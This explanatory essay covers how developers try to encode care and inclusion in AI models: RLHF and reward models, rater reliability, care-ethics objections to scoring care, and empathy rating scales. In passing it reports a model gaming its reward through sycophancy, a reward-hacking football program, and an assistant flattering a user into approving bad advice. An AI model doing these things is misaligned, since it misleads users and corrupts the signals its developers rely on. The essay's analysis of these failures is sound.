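# Encoding care and inclusion in AI systems: measurement, the choice of human raters, and cultural bias in the data

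## What does it mean to encode care or inclusion in an AI system?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn these models into assistants, which millions of people now use for advice, therapy and company as well as for office work. Developers therefore want the assistants to treat users kindly and people of different backgrounds fairly. They have no formula for either quality, so in practice, encoding care or inclusion in an AI system means gathering judgements about which texts are kind or fair, and then adjusting the model until it produces more text of the approved sort.

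Value data are the text, ratings or written principles from which a model learns what counts as good behaviour. A rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, that scores or ranks replies. Many papers use the term "annotator" or "labeller" instead.

### Where values enter a language model

Values enter an AI system through the text developers first train it on, the example replies they show it, raters' preferences between replies, and written principles.

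The initial training, or pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford University survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), traces where it comes from. Most developers include at least part of Common Crawl, which takes monthly snapshots of the open web, and add books and computer code. An active minority of users writes most of the web, and these users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Psychologists have long drawn too many of their experimental subjects from the same societies. Developers then filter the crawl for quality. One common filter keeps the pages to which a small model trained on Wikipedia assigns a high probability, which favours standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register. Developers choose such filters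 to get clean text, but the choice also has moral effects, because a model trained on thousands of advice columns about ageing parents, for example, will tend to repeat their usual advice.

After pretraining, a model can only continue a text, so developers then train it on pairs of a request and a good answer, a stage called instruction tuning. People wrote many of the early examples by hand. Increasingly, as Ziems and colleagues report, developers generate them with another model, and the older model's tendencies then pass to the newer one.

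Preferences are a looser kind of instruction. The rater compares two or more replies to the same request and picks the better one, without having to write a good reply or explain the choice. This is attractive for qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can define.

Written principles are the newest of these sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model to have, and explains "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude generates training material from it, including sample conversations, replies that fit the principles and rankings of possible replies, so written principles also produce some of the examples and preferences used in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's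 comparable document, the Model Spec, as a target for training and evaluation written mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic writes mainly for the model.

### Learning from human preferences, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preferences central. It trains a model to produce replies that score highly with a second model, the reward model, which developers have fitted to human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the recipe that OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the standard one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe in detail.

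OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors answered about 13,000 prompts (the text that a user sends) with the kind of replies the company wanted. OpenAI then trained its existing model, GPT-3, on these demonstrations.

Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine replies quickly yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on this dataset, which covered about 33,000 prompts.

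A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Engineers build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which would choose the next word, with one that outputs the score. They then train it on pairs of replies that people have compared, adjusting it to give the preferred reply the higher score. A wider gap between the two scores means a more confident prediction. After training, the model can score replies that no person has read. Ouyang and colleagues found that such models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose comparisons had trained them, and about 70% of those made by labellers left out of the training.

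The score has no unit and no natural zero. Only differences between scores matter in training, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. OpenAI had to choose a zero, and used the average score of its own labellers' demonstrations.

In the last step, the assistant receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a score from the reward model. A learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, without human labels. The company also penalised the assistant for differing too much from the version trained on demonstrations, since a model trained to raise its score can find replies that score well without being good. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. If raters prefer replies that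 agree with them, for instance, the model can raise its score through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, including by agreeing with their false beliefs.

Developers have since changed this method. Some train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and some have a model rank the replies using written principles. These changes save labour and computation, but someone still has to decide, case by case or in a general instruction, which of two replies is better.

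### The daughter and the two replies

Suppose a woman's mother wants her to move back home and look after her, but the woman does not want to. She asks an AI assistant what she should do.

Reply A stresses her right to set limits. It tells her that she can love her mother and still refuse, and that her own work and friendships count. It also offers a few sentences she could use to explain what she is and isn't willing to take on. Reply B stresses duty to family. It tells her that her mother's need gives her a real obligation, then suggests ways to share the care, such as a sibling taking the weekends, a paid carer covering some days, or regular long visits instead of a move. Both replies acknowledge that she feels torn, and both are polite and well written. Which one is more caring?

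Which reply is better depends largely on facts that her message leaves out. The mother may be gravely ill or just lonely. If the daughter has given in to her mother all her life, reply A could be the first support she has had. But if adult children in her family normally look after their parents, she may want help doing that without giving up everything else, and reply A might sound like advice from someone who has not understood the problem. An assistant could reasonably ask her some questions first, and a rater might prefer that to either reply. But two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about what a daughter owes her mother.

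The developers' written principles do not settle it either. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lists respect for the user's right to make decisions about her own life, which favours reply A. It also tells the model to give weight to her long-term flourishing and counts "encouraging genuine connection" as a sign of real care, which could be read as support for reply B. The same document describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and either reply could become paternalistic or moralising. OpenAI concedes the general point about its own rules: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" where ethics and values are concerned.

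A reward model would still give each reply a score immediately, based on judgements people had already made about similar cases. If most of those labellers had chosen the reply about limits, reply A would score higher. If the developer had instead hired people who mostly chose the reply about family, reply B would score higher, even though both texts were unchanged. Calibration means fixing what the points on a scale mean by tying them to the judgements of a chosen group of people, and here it determines which reply wins.

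### Four words that developers run together

Care means attending to what a particular person needs and responding in a way that serves their good, judged partly by how they receive it. This is different from a caring tone. Philosophers have given much fuller accounts, but even under this short definition, care depends on the person's situation and reaction, which are outside the text of a reply.

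Empathic communication is a narrower term for words that acknowledge and respond to someone's feelings so that the person feels understood. It describes only the text, so a program can produce empathic communication whether or not it feels anything.

Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads the reader to infer friendly and trustworthy intent. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) take a very similar definition from social psychology, where warmth is a basic dimension of how people judge whether others mean to help or harm them. To make models warmer, they trained the models on replies with more expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation of the user. This was a sensible way to produce warmth, but the terms overlap with those used for care and inclusion. Empathy is treated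 as part of warmth, and "inclusive" refers to words such as "we", which have no necessary connection with the inclusion of social groups.

Inclusion means treating people of different groups as belonging, and it covers who is represented, who is served well and whose speech is allowed. Ziems and colleagues describe how a model can fail at this. It causes representational harm when it stereotypes a group or leaves it out, and quality-of-service harm when it works worse for some users, such as speakers of non-standard dialects, than for others. A single conversation may not reveal either failure. An assistant that gave reply A to every daughter in the world could sound kind each time and still serve some families much better than others.

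Company announcements seldom distinguish between warmth, empathy and care. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which introduced a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, describes the default tone of one variant as "warmer and more empathetic". Its example compares two replies to a user who has spilled coffee on herself before a meeting. The older model's reply opens with sympathy for how bad that feels and ends with practical tips. The newer model's reply opens by telling her that nobody thought she was an idiot, then coaches her out of her embarrassment. A reader could easily find the newer reply warmer but the older one more empathic, since it acknowledges her feeling before arguing with it. The same announcement offers users an experimental setting for how warm the replies should be. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, by the OpenAI executive Simo, describes adapting the assistant's tone, with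 more empathy for health or relationships and more directness for search. Developers can adjust tone in this way, but it is much less clear that they can adjust care.

Lambert shows a blunt and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. Both recommend some practice and some rest, so the advice is much the same and only the warmth differs. In the daughter's case, the two replies can be equally warm but point her towards different lives. A rater who scores only warmth will distinguish between the first two replies but miss the difference that matters in the second pair.

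### Agreement between raters, and what a score measures

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is consistent but wrong, and ratings of care can likewise be consistent without measuring care accurately.

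Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who produced none of that data, agreed 77.3% of the time. They regard these rates as quite high for such a complex task. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so the labellers clearly shared many preferences, though they also disagreed often. The figures cover many kinds of requests, most of them unrelated to anyone's feelings, and they measure only reliability.

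The same paper acknowledges limits to the validity of its measures. It measures truthfulness with two tests and notes that they capture only a small part of what the word means. Labellers were asked for a time to mark replies as potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The paper also notes that the labellers had not written the prompts and might misread what the user intended. This last problem is serious for care. If care depends partly on how the person receives it, the daughter is the best-placed judge of the two replies, but the rater is a stranger reading her message.

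High agreement among raters can mislead. If a developer hired ten counsellors with the same training, all ten might prefer reply A. The score would be perfectly reliable but might measure approval of personal independence rather than care. Raters may also disagree because they hold different views of family, even when they have read both replies closely. A developer can reduce this disagreement with stricter instructions, but then the person who writes them decides which view the raters apply. Ziems and colleagues note that managers and clients often make such decisions about values already.

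### Three problems for anyone who builds on such scores

To encode care in an AI system, developers must decide what to measure. Friendly phrases are easy to count and raters can judge tone from the text, but whether a response was good for a particular person may become clear only months later. The more convenient the measure, the greater the risk that a model trained on it will improve at something other than care.

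They must also decide whose judgement sets the scale. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Any developer who ranks replies A and B relies on such a group, whether or not the company identifies it. One proposed solution is pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing systems to represent several value systems rather than one average. Developers would still have to decide which value systems to represent, and which of them should guide the reply to this daughter.

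Raters also don't choose what is in the existing data. The InstructGPT prompts were more than 96% English. If most of the pretraining text about adult daughters and their mothers comes from a few countries, a model will be more likely to give one of the two replies before anybody has compared them. That reply will then seem normal to developers who grew up with the same advice.

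## Can care be expressed as a quantity?

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that begins with relationships between particular people, whereas older theories begin with rules, rights or consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits the theory's first explicit statements to Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the early 1980s. Care ethicists have since written the fullest accounts of what care consists of, and some object to scoring it. Their objection matters to AI developers because a reward model can only output a score. If care cannot be scored, an AI system trained to raise that score is learning something other than care.

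### Care as a relation

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, describes care as a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", and holds that the carer's care must somehow be completed in the cared-for. She sets out the conditions for this relation in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*. The carer puts her own projects aside as far as she can, listens to what the other person is going through, and is moved to respond to the need. The other person then acknowledges the effort, though not necessarily with thanks. A baby may wriggle and smile, a patient may sigh with relief, or a student may get on happily with the work. Without some such acknowledgement, the carer may deserve credit for trying, but Noddings would not call it a caring relation.

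In *Caring in education* (2005), Noddings criticises researchers who score teachers on observable behaviours and take a high score to mean that the teacher cares, even though the students may disagree. Some teachers work conscientiously towards goals they have set for their students. Noddings grants that these teachers care in one sense of the word, but their students still complain that nobody cares.

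The political theorist Joan Tronto defines care much more broadly. She and Berenice Fisher include everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) divides the process into four phases and ties each to a moral quality that people acquire by practising it. Her 2013 book *Caring Democracy* added a fifth phase, "caring with", and tied it to solidarity. This phase requires a society to meet needs in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom for everyone. The table applies the five phases to the woman whose mother wants her to move back home.

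| Phase | Quality | In the daughter's case |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Seeing that she feels torn, and asking whether her mother is ill or lonely |
| Caring for: accepting that someone must act | Responsibility | Working out what falls to her, a sibling or a paid carer |
| Caregiving: doing the work | Competence | Giving advice that is correct, for example about what paid care costs |
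| Care-receiving: looking at the response | Responsiveness | Finding out a month later how things are, and what she needs now |
| Caring with: sharing care fairly | Solidarity | Asking why the work falls on daughters |

A rater can look for attentiveness in a single reply, and a rater who knows the subject can check competence. Responsiveness cannot show in the answer to a first message, because she has not yet received anything to respond to. Solidarity concerns how a whole society divides the work. (The "6-Pack of Care", a proposal for governing AI, builds on Tronto's list.)

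Tronto does not oppose assessment as such. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, she recalls a teacher who said that you can just tell which school buildings have caring staff. Tronto believed her, but thought that citizens without this tacit knowledge also needed a way to judge, so she looked for a more systematic basis.

### The argument against a score

These texts yield an argument against scoring care, which has four premises:

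1. Care answers to a particular person.
2. It depends on how that person receives it.
3. It unfolds over time.
4. It sometimes opposes what the person wants now.

A stranger who scores one reply can observe none of this, so the score does not measure care. Whether other kinds of score can measure it depends on how much each premise rules out.

Noddings rejects the idea that what morality requires of one person it requires of anyone in sufficiently similar conditions. She thinks conditions are rarely similar enough. In *Care ethics in theory and practice* (2024), an interview with Iris Parra Jounou, Tronto remarks that even next-door neighbours care differently. A reward model that sees only the prompt and the reply will give the same reply the same score for any two users who write the same words. Developers can partly fix this by supplying facts about the user and letting the score depend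 on them. The idea that care is for a particular person therefore rules out scores that ignore the person, but not all scores. A harder problem is that training on many users' scores combines them as if seven points meant the same for each person, which it may not.

Models also seem to handle relationships differently from people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements change a great deal when the person acting is a caregiver rather than an observer, for example when someone breaks a law for a parent rather than a stranger. The judgements of many language models shift less, or inconsistently. This evidence comes from invented scenarios, so it does not show how these models would treat a user who asks for help.

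Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, argues that care comes in degrees and can be real without being recognised. Noddings and the philosopher Eva Kittay hold instead that an action is not care until the other person takes it up as care. Kittay compares caring with curing, which a doctor achieves only if the patient gets well. Bennett replies that a patient in a coma can catch pneumonia and recover without knowing that anyone treated him, so even cure does not require recognition. Noddings also admits that the person being cared for may respond out of kindness when he does not feel cared for, which makes his response an uncertain sign.

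This conclusion helps anyone who wants to measure care. A scale would be of no use if care were either present or absent, but people can at least try to rank things that come in degrees. A ranking still falls well short of a quantity. One reply may be more attentive and another more competent, and Bennett's argument doesn't establish how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other.

Neither side gives much support to having a stranger rate a text. Tronto allows other people to judge when the receiver cannot respond, but she means people in the care setting, who can see what happened. Noddings, in a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics*, says that the carer receives the other person's feelings and does not project herself into his situation. A rater who asks how she would feel if she got reply A is projecting in the way Noddings warns against. Reception therefore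 counts against third-party scores, including empathy scales that researchers apply to text alone. If anything, it supports using scores from the person who received the care.

**Time.** Suppose the daughter writes to the assistant every evening for six months. A developer could add up the scores of the separate replies and call the total the score of the relationship. But the developer could raise that total by improving each reply's score on its own. If she slowly stops talking to her sister because the assistant is easier company, none of those scores will reflect the loss. Someone who judged the six months as a whole could take it into account. The premise therefore rules out single-reply scores and any total built from them, but not scores for longer periods.

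Noddings says a carer may decline a request because she disapproves of it or lacks the means, provided she tries to preserve the relation. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, lists several reasons a parent or machine might refuse what someone wants. The carer's own goals may override the other person's. The person may later be grateful for the refusal. The person's goals may conflict, so the carer serves the higher ones. Some things may also be good for people regardless of what they want.

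A developer could build a score on any of these, for instance by asking users later (the second) or by using an outside measure of well-being (the fourth). So the premise rules out only scores that equal the user's immediate approval. However, it also casts doubt on the recipient's own ratings, which seemed to solve the problem of reception. The daughter knows best how a reply felt, but her rating that day is a poor measure of care if caring for her meant telling her something unwelcome. Asking her months later helps, although if the assistant has persuaded her by then that its bad advice was good, she may sincerely thank it.

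None of the four premises rules out every possible score. The other half of Noddings's definition raises a more radical objection, because it requires that the carer be moved by the other person's need. No rating can establish that, even one from a contented recipient after six months. Anyone who accepts this condition must conclude that every score measures only the outward side of care. The objection doesn't apply if care is defined as attention and a response that serves the person's good, with no feeling required. The four premises are then reasons to collect better scores, which recipients would give after some delay and for a whole course of dealings. Such scores are slow and expensive to collect. OpenAI's contractors could rank replies to tens of thousands of prompts for InstructGPT because they didn't have to wait to see how anyone's life turned out.

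### From rewards to preferences

Christian, who writes on the history of AI alignment, argues that training methods have nevertheless been moving towards something like a caregiving relationship. He describes three stages.

In the first, engineers wrote the reward by hand, as a manager sets incentives for a subordinate. The results were often absurd. Two graduate students gave a football-playing program a fraction of a goal's reward for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball to collect that reward many times a second. Christian found the same failure in a family. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding him water, which would have earned her a high score on a count of helpful acts.

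In the second stage, called inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers from a person's behavior what reward the person seems to be pursuing. Researchers at Stanford used it to teach a model helicopter to perform stunts by having it learn from human pilots' demonstrations. Christian compares this to an apprentice learning from a teacher, and to eighteen-month-old toddlers, who will help an adult reach an object without being asked. The machine adopts someone else's goal, which is an important part of care. But it can learn only what people can demonstrate, and if it watches a compulsive gambler, it will infer that he wants to gamble.

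Learning from preferences came next. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which was closer to a backflip. The person only had to recognise a good backflip and did not need to be able to do one. A few hundred choices, made in about an hour, were enough to train the robot.

The methods did not progress toward caregiving as steadily as this order suggests. Christian notes that inverse reinforcement learning adopts the user's goals, whereas RLHF produces the reply that a focus group would approve of most. For care, that is partly a step back, because a panel's approval replaces the user's goals. He also argues that true care empowers people to care for one another and, where possible, to stop needing care, a requirement that none of the three methods includes. If an assistant met this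 requirement, the daughter might use it less often, which is hard to reconcile with scoring it by how much she likes each reply.

### Values that form in the relationship

All three methods assume that people have goals or preferences that a machine can discover. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people generate values through the practice of caring, as they find that something matters to them, put it into words, commit themselves to it and act on it with others. He denies that values are fixed objects "waiting to be elicited and encoded". He argues that most current AI systems cater to users by supplying what they already want, whereas a caring system would support the activities through which people come to want things worth wanting.

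He names four skills that such a system should leave people room to practise: letting new concerns affect them, finding words for those concerns, committing themselves under uncertainty, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. If an assistant drafts the daughter's message to her mother in ten seconds, she may miss the chance to discover what she thinks by writing it herself.

Rousse's claim is more fundamental than the four premises because it puts the target of measurement in doubt. If the daughter forms her view of what she owes her mother while talking to the assistant, the assistant has partly shaped her later approval, so that approval is not an independent check on it. But the claim is easy to overstate, because she had some settled wishes before she typed anything, including the wish not to move. Rousse's argument is also conceptual, with no experiment behind it,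 and he grants that caring in his broad sense is morally neutral, so drug cartels care about their operations too. He does not reject evaluation. He suggests asking whether a system supports or replaces the user's own work of articulation, and whether it strengthens or bypasses coordination between people. Researchers could try to measure those things, though Rousse does not say how.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, raise a related objection about preferences. They define a preference as something a user would choose if asked, and a relational obligation as something a system's design produces, often without anyone choosing it. A companion app that remembers every conversation and mirrors the user's moods creates an attachment over weeks, and with it duties for the company that built the app. Comparing two replies does not capture that attachment, so they conclude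 that optimising for preferences "cannot represent relational ethics at all".

Pasandi and Pasandi's best example is Replika, an app that its maker, Luka, marketed as a companion that cares. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Luka removed the chatbot's romantic and sexual features without warning. Users described grief and rejection. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School working paper that found that the share of posts about mental health on the app's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. People who post on a forum are not a fair sample of users, and the share stayed small. Still, a rater comparing replies could not have foreseen the harm, because it came from users' bond with the chatbot and the company's decision to alter it.

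The example shows only that preferences between single replies miss obligations of this kind, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. People can also have preferences about whole relationships, and Luka could have asked its users whether they wanted notice of such a change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. A preference records which option someone favours but not what the options mean to them, so it cannot distinguish a rule that constitutes a social practice from one that merely regulates it. The daughter might visit every Sunday because she enjoys it or because that is what being a daughter means in her family, and her choice would look the same either way.

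Pasandi and Pasandi propose that companies assess the relational effects of such products before release, alongside ordinary alignment training. They admit that nobody has validated an instrument for measuring how deeply a user has bonded with a system.

### Patients who score their doctors

Medicine has such an instrument for the relationship between doctor and patient. Stewart Mercer and colleagues in Scotland published the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure in 2004, and doctors have used it widely since. Patients do the scoring, in line with Noddings's argument.

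After a consultation, the patient answers ten questions about how good the doctor was at:

- making the patient feel at ease
- letting the patient tell their story
- really listening
- taking an interest in the patient as a whole person
- fully understanding the patient's concerns
- showing care and compassion
- being positive
- explaining things clearly
- helping the patient to take control
- making a plan of action with the patient.

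Patients answer each question on a scale from poor (one point) to excellent (five), so the total lies between 10 and 50. They can also mark a question as not applicable. The questions cover much of what Tronto calls attentiveness and some of what she calls competence, and they concern a whole meeting rather than a single remark.

This is a good reply to the claim that care cannot be scored, but a developer would inherit its limits. Most patients give high marks, which makes it hard to tell good doctors from very good ones. Patients answer soon after the meeting, before they know whether the plan worked. They can judge whether the doctor listened but may not know whether the diagnosis was right.

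Mercer's group estimated that a doctor needs about 50 completed questionnaires before the average reaches a reliability of 0.8, meaning that four-fifths of the variation between doctors' averages reflects real differences between the doctors. The standard Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of a single questionnaire as 0.8 ÷ (50 − 49 × 0.8), or about 0.07. So roughly 7% of the variation in individual scores comes from differences between doctors, and the rest comes from differences between patients, what happened in each meeting, and chance. Averaging makes it possible to compare doctors by reducing this other variation, but a care ethicist would say that some of that variation is the care. RLHF needs a reliable score for one reply to one person, which averaging over many meetings doesn't provide.

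A developer could still ask users these questions after a conversation, and their answers would be better evidence of care than a stranger's rating. But the answers would not guard against sycophancy, because a user the assistant has flattered may well report that it understood her concerns.

### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people can keep them submissive. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He acknowledged that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

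Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, spoke at the same conference and disagreed with the framing. She called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

Hinton proposes a motive, but to train a model developers would need cases and judgements about them. They would have to decide which needs count, when the system may overrule the person, and how to check that the motive survives as the system grows more capable. The analogy with mothers is an awkward guide to these decisions. Mothers favour their own children, and Noddings observes that human altruism generally follows blood lines and proximity. A system with millions of users would have to treat them all as its own children, which no mother does, or follow a rule about whose needs come first. Children also grow up, and Christian counts preparing them for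 independence as part of good parenting, whereas Hinton chose the analogy because he expects people to remain the weaker party permanently.

Li's alternative treats adults as adults, but it is no closer to a specification, because someone must still decide what counts as preserving agency. Rousse's questions are a start. A developer could test, for example, whether the daughter can give her own reasons for her decision a month later. But this test would favour a woman who decides alone over one who is content to let her family settle the matter together.

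### Should AI systems have empathy at all?

Some ethicists raise objections that come before any of these measurements. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, summarise a 2022 argument about healthcare by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather. They argue that a system that can only recognise emotions makes emotional manipulation easier, while one that simulates sharing them deceives the patient and undermines what people mean by empathy and expect from it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further and holds that purely robotic care of old people would be dystopian even if they chose it and felt happier with it, because they would lack real social relations and respect. If he is right, even perfect scores from every patient would not show that the care was good.

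Graves and Compson agree with Sparrow about purely robotic care, but they regard some robotic care as inevitable and want it to be as compassionate as possible. They cite Sharkey and Sharkey, who argue that the benefits of robot companions need not depend on deception. They also cite research by Aronsson on elderly patients in Japan, some of whom prefer a robot because they do not feel obliged to give anything back. Graves and Compson take seriously the worry that people will lose the chance to practise caring, so they recommend that AI assist human carers without replacing them.

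If machines will inevitably look after people, they should notice pain and act to relieve it. It does not follow that they should talk as though they felt it, which is what the charge of deception concerns. A system could ask a patient where it hurts, call a nurse and say plainly that it is a machine. Whether that would count as compassion depends on the definition. Graves and Compson describe human compassion as an emotional response to suffering that motivates a person to relieve it, and allow that the processes in a machine may differ.

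They also claim that a compassionate AI would explicitly aim to relieve suffering, whereas other systems use a proxy. They think healthcare suits this purpose because it already measures health outcomes and bodily responses, but these are also proxies. They define suffering as an unpleasant or anguished experience of losing, or facing the loss of, some part of oneself, which no monitor records directly. Two of the uses they recommend are dementia care and palliative care, where many patients could not fill in a ten-question form. A relative or nurse would have to answer for them, or a sensor would have to provide the data instead.

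## How is empathy scored, and do the raters agree?

Patients can score a doctor because they were at the consultation. Researchers who study written conversations often have only the text, so they ask other people to read it and score the replies. These scores measure empathic communication rather than care.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how much empathy scores depend on who gives them. Experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and language models scored the same 200 conversations, 50 for each of four scales. The journal version (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February, and its abstract gives the same number of conversations and ratings.

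### Four scales

Empathetic Dialogues (2018), the oldest of the four, had 810 crowdworkers chat in pairs. One person described a situation that fitted a given emotion, such as sadness or pride, and the other replied without seeing the emotion's name. Raters answer three questions about the replies on a five-point scale. Only one question, whether the replies showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings, is about empathy. The other two are about relevance and fluency.

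EPITOME (2020) is a scale for empathy in online mental health support, and its public data are replies to posts on Reddit. Raters mark each of three things in a reply as absent, weak or strong. "Emotional reactions" are expressions of warmth or concern. "Interpretations" communicate an understanding of what the person feels and has experienced. For "explorations", raters judge whether the reply makes "an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings".

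For the Perceived Empathy data (2024), 501 people each described a complex personal situation. Another 233 people wrote replies to some of these accounts, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot answered the rest. Kumar and colleagues used only the human replies. Raters answer nine questions on a seven-point scale. Six concern whether the recipient would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen on reading the reply. The other three cover emotional support, practical advice and the effort that went into the reply.

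Kumar and colleagues designed the fourth scale, Lend an Ear, themselves. In four-minute chats, participants supported a partner, played by a language model, who had a worry about work. Raters judged on a five-point scale how far the supporter did three desirable things (validating emotions, encouraging the partner to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding) and three undesirable ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves, and dismissing emotions).

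Some of these 21 questions are about visible behaviour. A rater who thinks a reply explored someone's feelings can point to the sentence that did it. Others require the rater to imagine a state of mind, such as whether a stranger would feel accepted.

The scales also treat advice differently. Perceived Empathy counts it as a form of support, whereas Lend an Ear counts it as a fault if nobody asked for it. The woman whose mother wants her to move home did ask what she should do, so neither scale would penalise an assistant for telling her. If she had only described her situation, a list of ways to share the care would have raised the reply's Perceived Empathy score and lowered its Lend an Ear score. None of the 21 questions is about whether the advice is right, so replies A and B would probably get similar scores.

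### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read 100 replies and mark each as empathic or not. They agree on 70. But if each of them had marked half the replies as empathic at random, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

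A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is again assumed to be 50%.

Chance agreement rises when raters give nearly everything the same mark. If both mark 90 of the 100 replies as empathic, they will agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so agreeing on 85 gives a kappa of only 0.17. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters judge empathy differently, or that the replies hardly differ.

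Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike. On a seven-point scale, a 5 against a 6 would count as heavily as a 1 against a 7. Kumar and colleagues used weighted kappa, which squares the difference between the two scores, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a six-point gap as 36. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared difference divided by the average expected by chance. If two raters' average squared difference is 0.8, and pairing their scores at random would give 2.0, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.60.

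How closely raters appear to agree depends heavily on the statistic used. Many studies of language models as judges treat the experts' median score as the truth and report an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. F1 needs categories, so researchers either count only exact matches or split the scale into low and high. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16.4 out of 100 for exact matches. Splitting the scale in two gave scores from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off, with an average of 68.4. A company could therefore report a much higher score by choosing a favorable cut-off.

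### Three experts, a crowd and three models

The three experts all co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They received a short overview and the same questions as the crowdworkers, and each independently gave 1,050 scores. The crowd's scores for the three older scales came from the original studies, which had one to four raters per conversation. The researchers hired 150 crowdworkers to score the Lend an Ear conversations.

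The language models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or early 2025. They performed similarly, so the main results use Gemini alone.

The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts' median score and Gemini's score, and 0.33 between the experts' median score and the crowd's average score. (The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its question-by-question results yield 0.33.) The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

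One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's particular trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged him to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas the experts never split this way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may have put in less effort or given supporters credit for meaning well. EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts' agreement. Averaging several crowdworkers' scores did not close the gap either.

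The comparison between Gemini's figure of 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 favours Gemini in two ways. The experts' figure compares one expert with another, while Gemini's compares it with the median of three people, which is less affected by one person's odd scores. Gemini's prompt also set out the researchers' view of good empathic communication and included three conversations with the experts' scores, whereas the crowdworkers on the three older scales had not seen any of these experts' scores.

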